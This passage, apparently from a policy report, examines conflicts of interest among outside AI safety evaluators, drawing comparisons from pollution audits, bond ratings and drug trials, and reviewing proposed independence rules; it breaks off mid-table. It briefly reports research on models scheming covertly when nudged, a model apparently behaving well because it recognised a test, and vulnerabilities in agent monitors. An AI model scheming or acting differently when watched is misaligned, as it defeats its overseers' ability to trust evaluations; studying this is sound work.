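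Free computing is a milder version of the same tie. An evaluator such as METR might hesitate to publish harsh criticism for fear of losing its free tokens. With plenty of tokens, an evaluator can also run more attempts and find abilities it would otherwise miss. A developer that cut off the supply would therefore reduce the testing of its own model, which makes the threat worse than the loss of money suggests.

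### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The arrangements behind FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, combined a fee, privileged access and a promise of secrecy. FrontierMath tests ability rather than danger, but the same arrangements would raise the same doubts about a safety test.

Epoch kept the problems unpublished, which seemed to keep them away from AI companies. The mathematicians who wrote them signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them into common online editing tools. Most of the mathematicians didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and would receive the problems.

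On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored a little over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four previous versions hadn't mentioned the company, and the new one didn't say that OpenAI had access to the problems.

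The rest came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied there with an apology. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder, or revealing OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

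- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them.
- It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those it would get the problems without the solutions.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, and got it just before the launch of o3.

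Epoch's statements didn't entirely agree with each other. Besiroglu first described the set of 50 as unseen by OpenAI and wrote as though it already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for the o3 score until it had used it. Besiroglu also blamed the contract for the secrecy, but Epoch acknowledged in its later clarification that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them this, without naming the company, and hadn't told others. The contract explains why nobody was told the name "OpenAI", but much of the remaining secrecy was due to Epoch's own carelessness.

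Glazer personally believed the score because he thought OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems and had no incentive to lie about its internal results. The second reason is hard to accept, since a company launching a model gains from a record score, though he may have meant that OpenAI would lose a lot if Epoch's later test exposed a false one. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the material. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

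Several commenters on the LessWrong post wanted the agreement in writing. Others thought the agreement missed the main danger, which they saw as a company with the test problems running every small experimental model on them and keeping whichever changes raised the score. The test would then steer the company's research even if it never trained on an answer, and its competitors couldn't do the same.

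One commenter estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch's largest listed donation of 2024 was about $4.1 million, so the commission may have been worth between a tenth and half of that. This was a lot of money for Epoch at the time but very little for OpenAI.

Epoch's tie to OpenAI did the clearest harm at publication, because Epoch let OpenAI control when readers learned facts they needed to judge o3's score, though none of this shows that the score was wrong. The tie also affected the contributors, some of whom might have refused to write problems for an AI company.

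Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements. Its list of funders and clients now includes the original commission. It has continued to work for OpenAI, which soon commissioned harder problems and in 2026 paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data and a tool to verify answers to a set of open problems. Epoch AI doesn't disclose how much it is paid for its work, so readers can see that the relationship continues but not how large it is.

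### Shares, jobs and friends

People who move from a developer to an evaluator may still own shares in the developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that employees of AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time, so a new evaluator may own a stake without wanting to. Someone with $2 million in unsold shares loses $20,000 for each 1% fall in the price. Very few evaluation reports would move the price that much, but one that delayed an important release might. The financial pressure would be strongest when the evaluator was deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold.

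Evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they used to work for a developer or hope to. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be agreeable, and can act on it just by not running one more experiment. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic was in this position. Former employees have less to gain from pleasing the developer and know where to look for problems, but they may go easy on old colleagues or be hard on an employer they left unhappily.

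Friendships between the two groups can also be useful, because people tell friends things they wouldn't put in a formal answer. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking secrets to an outside researcher. It said that they had broken clear rules about sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this, and told the Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, as Boise State Public Radio notes. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but its remaining employees will probably be more careful about whom they talk to, and evaluators may hear less as a result.

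Evaluators also share donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides most of Epoch's donations, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a grant that helped Apollo get started. Evaluators hire each other as well. Epoch lists paid work for METR in 2025 on a software engineering benchmark. A donor can influence evaluators without interfering with any result, because groups that want its money will study the risks it cares about. If several of these groups agree that a risk is serious, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have chosen the question, and even the method, for the same reason.

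### Evaluators with something else to sell

Apollo began as a nonprofit project and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors and set up a product arm, which makes Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and catches dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) says it expects AI safety to become a large market and intends to "build out and shape this market". It is prioritising customers that develop or use the most advanced agents.

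Apollo therefore has reasons both to understate and to overstate the problems it finds. The developers it evaluates are possible customers, or at least partners, and it may not want to offend them. But every finding that agents misbehave also gives companies a reason to buy a monitor, which Apollo sells. The conflict is sharpest when Apollo tests monitors that developers build themselves. In 2026 it ran pilots on Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent may take its next action, and on OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* reports that the second pilot found vulnerabilities, which Apollo is helping OpenAI to fix. The vulnerabilities are probably real, since OpenAI could easily have disputed them, but Apollo was still judging how serious the flaws in other companies' monitors were while selling its own.

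Apollo responds that demand for its research had outgrown what a nonprofit could supply, and that it keeps the product team separate. It has also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI. The other two directors can presumably outvote the mission director. Apollo published its rules on conflicts of interest eight weeks before it became a company, and the published parts don't cover selling a product to a company that Apollo also evaluates.

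Many others in the field have products. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay from Apollo, lists Irregular, Gray Swan and Goodfire among companies that build safety tools. Goodfire sells a platform for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

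In November OpenAI admitted Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire is using its own platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a supplier showing a client how well its product works is in a poor position to tell the public that the client's training is unsafe.

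On the day of the announcement, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire that summer for more than $5 billion. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays the story, Goodfire's managers decided that the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. They turned down a great deal of money, but if they would still consider an offer, a sale at $5 billion would give shareholders $3.75 billion more than the February valuation. Anything that lowered the chance of such a sale by one percentage point would cost shareholders $37.5 million on average, nearly three times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

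Anthropic has a tie to Goodfire too, having invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire is now examining the models of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The investment is probably too small to affect anyone's judgment, but OpenAI could cite it if Goodfire published something damaging.

### Who funds AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI developers. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded it after seven years at OpenAI. He names its funders in *The Launch of AVERI*, and they include Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former employees of leading AI companies. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered it free use of their models.

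The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance against AI risks and writes standards for them. It would benefit if audits became routine, because insurers need a way to tell careful customers from careless ones. Brundage expects insurers to push for audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes him as saying that "insurance moves fast". He may well be right, and he could easily have reached that view without the donation. The conflict of interest could matter most when thresholds are set. AVERI's staff helped to write AEF-1, and the institute wants to develop a more demanding standard. An insurer might prefer a standard that is cheap to apply and easy to use in setting premiums, even if another would catch more dangers.

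AVERI accepts donations from AI companies' employees, which METR would refuse. These donors may own shares that would lose value if audits delayed releases. Brundage sees their gifts as a sign of unease inside the industry, and described the donors as people "who know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. This is plausible, because paying for audits would be an odd way to protect one's shares unless the donors hoped for weak audits, and nothing suggests that they do. AVERI also excludes donations from executives, who would have more to protect.

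AVERI also responds that no donor provides a majority of its funding. It had raised $7.5 million at launch, so a single donor could still have given more than $3 million, and Brundage doesn't list the amounts. He adds that AVERI is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it plans some pilot audits. As long as it mostly does research and advocacy, its funders can influence what people consider a good audit, but not the verdict on a particular model.

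### Commitment to a view about AI risk

Evaluators can also want a finding to be true because they have argued for it. Apollo exists to reduce extreme risks from AI, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate in September 2026 about AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. That same month, the company argued on its Apollo Research blog that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators, and in November it became an embedded evaluator itself. If Apollo found that models don't scheme and that ordinary tests would have been enough, it would undermine both its public case and the market for its services.

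Such a view can affect the choice of tests before anyone sees a result. In December 2024, Apollo Research tested six models and reported that several were capable of scheming when it strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This was a reasonable way to find out what the models could do. But the study's title, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, leaves out the nudge, though the summary on Apollo's *Scheming research* page includes it. The title is accurate, but someone who read only the title would be more worried than the experiment warrants.

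Commitment can make the work better too. People who believe that scheming is possible will search longer for it, and are more likely to find it if it is there. They may be slower to accept a reassuring result. When Apollo found very little misbehaviour in Astra, it declined to treat this as good news because the model often seemed to know that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it and usually no reason to behave badly, so there are good grounds for trusting a clean result less than a bad one. This reasoning also suited Apollo's views, and a sceptic might suspect that Apollo would have believed a bad result more readily, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

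Epoch tries to avoid the problem by staying neutral. It doesn't lobby, and it says that its staff disagree about whether AI progress is good for the world. Such disagreement is a useful safeguard because someone has a reason to question a result that everyone else likes. It works less well when the whole staff benefits from the same outcome, as Epoch's staff might if its AI shares rose in value.

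## How far do conflicts of interest change findings?

Nobody appears to have measured how far conflicts of interest change the findings of AI safety evaluators. A good study would need evaluators with different ties to the developer to test the same model, and some way to establish the right answer. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the effect of conflicts on evaluators' judgments as a subject for further research.

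The closest evidence from AI is about which subjects evaluators cover. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares what developers and outsiders report about the social effects of AI models. Of the 248 sources it includes that appeared after a model's release, outsiders wrote 211, and developers wrote 17 about their own models only. In the other 20, a developer reported results for both its own models and other companies'. The comparison can show which subjects developers neglect, but not whether they report overly favorable results. The 20 mixed sources could be more useful for checking whether developers give their own models higher scores than rivals give those same models.

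*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues more specifically that a company that sells training data to a developer and also ranks models has a reason to design tests that suit its client. The argument is plausible, but measurements of the effect have to come from fields where people have audited, rated or tested things for longer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, certain heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Audit teams need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Even so, auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.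 Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random and changed the rules for them for two years:

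- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant couldn't replace it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

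The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of plants in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with a second measurement.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
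| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Smoke-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last two rows show what the false reports looked like. Auditors hired by the plants put nearly three-quarters of the smoke readings "just below" the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it. A narrow pass was presumably less likely to attract attention than a claim of very clean air. The new rules made these readings less common but did not eliminate them.

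Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. So the improvement wasn't simply due to honest firms volunteering for the trial. (When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the re-checks, the improvement was smaller than in the full sample and less certain statistically.)

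About six months after the last audit visits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The difference fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

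The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, probably because only they faced much risk of a serious penalty after an honest audit. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the pollution limit, but it ordered or threatened one of these penalties in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial doesn't show how much each part contributed. If the re-checks produced most of the effect, a central fund that pays auditors without re-checking their work might achieve little. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict of interest, because the old system combined payment by the client with very little oversight, and the new one changed both.

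There is some evidence about what each part of the reform did. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules jumped to 0.26 standard deviations above the earlier trend. This suggests the bonus mattered, although the researchers didn't vary it at random and something else might have changed at the same time. Higher income alone is a poor explanation, because firms working under both systems could have spent the extra money on better audits in both, but they reported differently in each. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor who expects occasional checks may still want a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring.

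*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief by 3ie, one of the trial's funders, calls the findings on false reporting "convincing". A 29-point gap between the auditors' readings and the re-checks supports that view. But the trial lasted only two years, and its authors warn that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Who pays for bond ratings

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who worked largely out of public view, credit rating agencies publish their opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay, and investors lose money if those opinions are wrong. S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970.

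*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used S&P's switch to charging issuers as a natural experiment. It compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, so anything that made a bond safer or riskier should have affected both. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. The rise occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

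The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues' 2011 summary, which covers corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, reports an average rise of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category and the rest had stayed put. That still saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. He found that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, relative to agencies that charged investors. When the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic about a company, that company also tended to be more profitable later. He therefore attributes the rise in S&P's ratings to better information.

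Both explanations could be partly right. An agency can learn more from its clients and still rate the most valuable ones too generously. Private information might also matter most for weak companies, which would explain why their ratings changed more. Similarly, a rule that removed an AI evaluator's financial tie to a developer could make its findings less accurate if the evaluator also lost its access.

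More recent evidence suggests that commercial pressure still affects ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who found that ratings from an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes how S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over ratings of mortgage-backed securities that were inflated before the financial crisis. A settlement shows that the government had a serious case, but doesn't measure how much of the inflation was due to fees.

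### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has by far the most evidence. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. They looked for studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 such studies, covering more than 8,000 trials. Lundh and colleagues concluded that manufacturer sponsorship leads to more favourable results and conclusions.

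According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the review's 2012 edition pooled 48 studies and found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome. At that ratio, if half of other trials were positive, about two-thirds of industry-funded ones would be.

Standard checks for bias in a trial, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, didn't explain the difference. A company can run a trial impeccably but test its drug against a weak competitor, or describe an ordinary result generously. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in others. If the conclusions matched in 90% of other studies, they would match in only about 75% of sponsored ones. The estimate comes from six papers, and the true ratio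 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.98, but it is a good reason to read a system card's measurements before its summary.

All this evidence is observational. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, so the data don't establish that sponsorship changes findings. The pattern isn't uniform either. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers in the Cochrane review also examined the size of a treatment's effect, but their results varied and couldn't be combined. In surgery, 6 of 11 studies found no link with sponsorship, although most of the 11 hadn't searched for trials systematically.

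Publishing a study's plan may help less than one would hope. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figures were 90% for trials with a public protocol and 84% for those without, but only 50 trials lacked one, too few to show that protocols make no difference. Highly cited trials are also an unusual sample, since favourable drug results probably attract citations. Readers can use a published protocol to spot omitted results, but publishing it doesn't make an easy test harder.

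### Biased judgment without lying

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their figures were false. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, studied a less deliberate kind of bias. They gave participants the same information about a fictional company and asked them to value it, some on behalf of a buyer and others on behalf of a seller. Participants' valuations favoured their own client, even in private judgments where they had an incentive to be accurate. They therefore seem to have believed their own biased figures.

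If the same thing happens to AI evaluators, their sincerity is weak evidence that their judgment is sound, and a penalty for lying wouldn't help much. But an exercise with a fictional company leaves out the lawsuits, licences and professional reputations that might make a real evaluator more careful. Duflo and colleagues present their trial partly as a test of earlier claims that auditors can't be impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Their auditors became more truthful when the incentives changed. But a pollution reading leaves less room for self-deception than a judgment about whether an AI model would resist its developer, so the trial is better evidence about fabrication than about sincere bias.

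Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron are the usual example of consulting fees corrupting an auditor. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services. Two broader studies don't fit this account very well. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress and found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a client might fail. Eisenberg and Macey (2004) found that Andersen's large clients did not have to correct their accounts significantly more often than clients of other big audit firms. Both findings are averages, so they can't rule out that consulting fees mattered at Enron. But even without the consulting work, Andersen would have risked losing about $25 million a year in audit fees if it offended Enron.

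### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

A common remedy is to disclose the conflict so that readers can allow for it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* suggests that AI evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't correct enough for the exaggeration.

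Suppose a jar of coins holds $20 and an adviser with a secret incentive says $23. After disclosing the incentive, the same adviser might say $28, either to offset the expected scepticism or because the listener has had fair warning. A listener who subtracts $3 then guesses $25, which is further off than the $23 they would have guessed if the incentive had stayed secret.

Later experiments don't always find this. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that disclosure could help when advisers could avoid the conflict, because some then avoided it so that they would have nothing to declare. An AI evaluator can turn down a fee or a shareholding, but it can't avoid depending on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

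Readers also need to know how much to correct for a conflict of interest. METR, for instance, admitted that it left some unflattering claims about companies out of its report, but readers can't work out from that admission how the report would have differed with them included.

### Would the effects be similar in AI?

Comparisons across industries are of limited help here. Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes to draw lessons for AI, but they didn't measure how effective the regimes were. The studies above give good reason to expect some bias towards whoever pays or chooses the evaluator. But their numbers can't be applied to AI evaluation, which differs from these fields in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller.

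On balance, having few clients probably increases an AI evaluator's bias. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full list lost about 7% of its work if it offended one. An evaluator with four developers of equal size as clients would lose 25%, which should make it more reluctant to offend. However, journalists and rival researchers read reports on famous AI models, whereas the Gujarat regulator gave most audits only a formal look. More readers make it likelier that somebody will notice a lenient report, although they can only notice what the report lets them check.

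The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two teams could measure the same chimney with the same methods and compare results. AI evaluation has no such agreed measurement. A model's score varies with the tester's effort, and experts may disagree about how dangerous a given score is. An evaluator can therefore bias a finding more easily, with less chance that a checker could prove it. Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be harder. A suspicious cluster of results just below a limit would be hard to detect in AI, because developers release too few leading models to show a clear pattern.

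AI models are in one respect easier to re-check than chimney emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second team run the same test on it. Random re-checks could discourage false scores if the developer gives both teams access, but they would do less to prevent generous interpretations of correct scores. Overall, the lack of an agreed way to measure AI safety tends to increase bias, mostly in the judgments that evaluators base on their tests.

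A nonprofit evaluator that refuses developers' fees avoids the financial tie examined in the bond study, which should reduce bias in the developer's favour. It still depends on developers for access and on donors for funding, and these may bias its findings in opposite directions. Kalkar and colleagues add that arrangements that require the developer to opt in create no incentive for independent evaluation. None of the studies above tests evaluators that refuse fees but depend on access and donors, so the effect of nonprofit status is less predictable than the effect of refusing fees.

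The auditors in Gujarat reported once a year, but AI evaluators may get only days with a model before its release. Short deadlines favour reassuring findings even when the evaluator has no conflict of interest. They can also hide a conflict, because nobody can tell whether an evaluator skipped an awkward test for lack of time or to please the developer. Frequent releases do help readers learn how reliable an evaluator is sooner than annual reports would, if users quickly find the faults it missed. But this applies more to everyday faults than to rare catastrophes, so the pace of releases probably makes matters worse overall.

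The effect on developers' behaviour is even less certain than the effect on reports. Brundage and colleagues expect a developer that anticipates an outside review to invest earlier in better safeguards, much as the dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution. They also describe internal pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model too soon, which an honest outside report could counteract. But the Gujarat plants faced a regulator that had disconnected the electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the trial. A developer that faces no comparable penalty for a bad report has less reason to change, even if the evaluator is truthful.

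## What independence rules have been proposed for AI auditors?

Some proposed rules for AI auditors limit an auditor's ties to the developer or require that they be disclosed. Others prevent the developer from choosing or paying the auditor, similar to what the researchers did in Gujarat. In September 2026, the executives of six AI companies pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a promise whose value depends on such rules. But NPR reported that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and that the balance of power between them and the companies is lopsided.

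### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with a report. According to Transluce's *Governance* web page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. So the people who wrote the standard largely work for the organisations that will have to meet it. They know from experience what goes wrong in an evaluation, but they also had a reason to avoid conditions they couldn't meet.

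The table shows some of AEF-1's provisions and the gaps they seem to leave.

| Subject | Provision | What it seems to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer didn't exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a rival developer |
| Shares | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it | Keeping the competitor as a shareholder |
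| Jobs | The evaluator states whether its staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Answering "No" about someone who left the developer last month |
| Other conflicts | The evaluator discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Deciding that an awkward tie isn't relevant |
| Time | An independent evaluation often needs 20 or more days | Accepting fewer |

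Bak-Coleman invented a case to show how much AEF-1's checklist could miss. A man leaves the AI company that he and his sister founded, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. His funding comes from the charity of their father, whom the siblings had asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

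AEF-1 does include a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator would almost certainly consider such a job offer relevant. METR, for instance, disclosed its employee's job talks with Anthropic although no specific question covered them. But an evaluator could have hidden such talks and still answered every specific question truthfully.

Bak-Coleman also gives the real examples of Tom Cunningham and Luke Hewitt. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job. Hewitt had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion before he co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither man seems to have hidden his past, since Bak-Coleman cites their personal websites, and nothing suggests that they evaluated OpenAI leniently. Still, an independence standard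 should require reports to disclose such ties.

The scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Asking auditors about a similar period would add only a line or two to AEF-1's checklist. Two American heart associations that write treatment guidelines also count ties to the maker of a competing drug. Under AEF-1, Goodfire could keep assessing OpenAI but would have to disclose Anthropic's investment in Goodfire if Anthropic still holds the stake.

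Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of future access, a harder problem to fix. Evaluators could disclose this hope, but readers would learn little because nearly every evaluator has it. Only a rule that binds developers could stop them from using access as leverage.

### Terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator depends even more on the developer's goodwill, because it works inside the company and may stay for months. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter, published on 18 September with more than 100 signatures, that sets terms for such work:

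- Frontier AI companies should neither own nor govern the evaluator, and should have no other significant commercial business with it.
- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.
- It should keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.
- It should be open about its methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation.

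The ban on ownership and governance is broader than AEF-1's rule on control because it covers all frontier companies, not only the developer under evaluation. Other terms are less clear. A consulting firm with billions in revenue might consider a $10 million contract with a developer insignificant, although many evaluators spend less than that in a year. The phrase "other reward" could be read to include future access, in which case a developer would break the rule by inviting back only evaluators who had reported favorably on it. This would be difficult to prove, because a developer is unlikely to put such a policy in writing.

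The letter also calls on companies to embed several evaluation organisations and to let them say where their conclusions differ. This is a good defence against auditor shopping, but only if the developer can't quietly drop an evaluator before it reports.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts between developers and evaluators include terms on access, security and the handling of information, independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection for the evaluator. Some of these aims conflict. To prevent leaks, a developer might log evaluators' activity, require them to use company laptops and forbid them to take copies away. The developer could then read evaluators' notes before the report was written, and evaluators who knew this might not write down a suspicion until they were nearly certain of it. The paper warns that too much control over notes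 and records could undermine an evaluator's independence. It mentions escrow as one measure, in which a neutral party holds the notes. This would give the developer less reason to fear a leak and the evaluator less reason to fear losing its records.

The paper also suggests rotating evaluators periodically so that they don't grow too close to the company. But a new team has to learn how the company works and may miss things the old team would have noticed. American accounting law deals with this by making the partner in charge of a listed company's audit step down after five years, while letting the firm stay. AI evaluators could similarly replace the lead evaluator and keep some of the team.

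### How much does an audit take on trust?

An auditor with no ties to the developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if it has too little information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) recommends that auditors judge a developer's systems and practices as well as verify its claims, so that a developer can't pass easily by claiming very little.

Their four AI Assurance Levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks meant to withstand deliberate deception by the developer. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't think the field is ready for the highest levels, partly for technical reasons.

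The levels are useful because they separate an auditor's independence from its access, and a report can be strong on only one of these. Suppose a fair auditor reports 90% of the serious faults it has a chance to see, and a lenient one reports 60%. If the fair auditor sees only half of the relevant records, it will report about 45% of the serious faults, which is fewer than the lenient auditor would report with full access. A developer could therefore hire a highly independent auditor and still control the result by deciding which records it sees.

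A stated level is also easier to check than a phrase such as "deep access". But an auditor that wanted to please its client might label a level 1 audit as level 2.

A third-party compliance review is a narrower check, in which an outsider examines whether a developer is following its own safety framework. If the framework requires certain tests to be finished before release, the reviewer can compare the date they ended with the release date. This takes much less judgment than deciding how dangerous a model is, so it leaves less room for bias, and ordinary audit firms could do much of the work. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework, so it could pass every review by promising little or by loosening a promise it was about to break. Reviewers could limit this by checking against the version in force when the work began and by listing every change since the last review.

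### Who chooses the auditor and who pays?

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the companies promised to admit outsiders but did not specify how the evaluators would be funded, what access they would have or whom they would report to. Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". The table compares the typical forms of five possible arrangements, though details vary between proposals.

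| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | The fund's managers |
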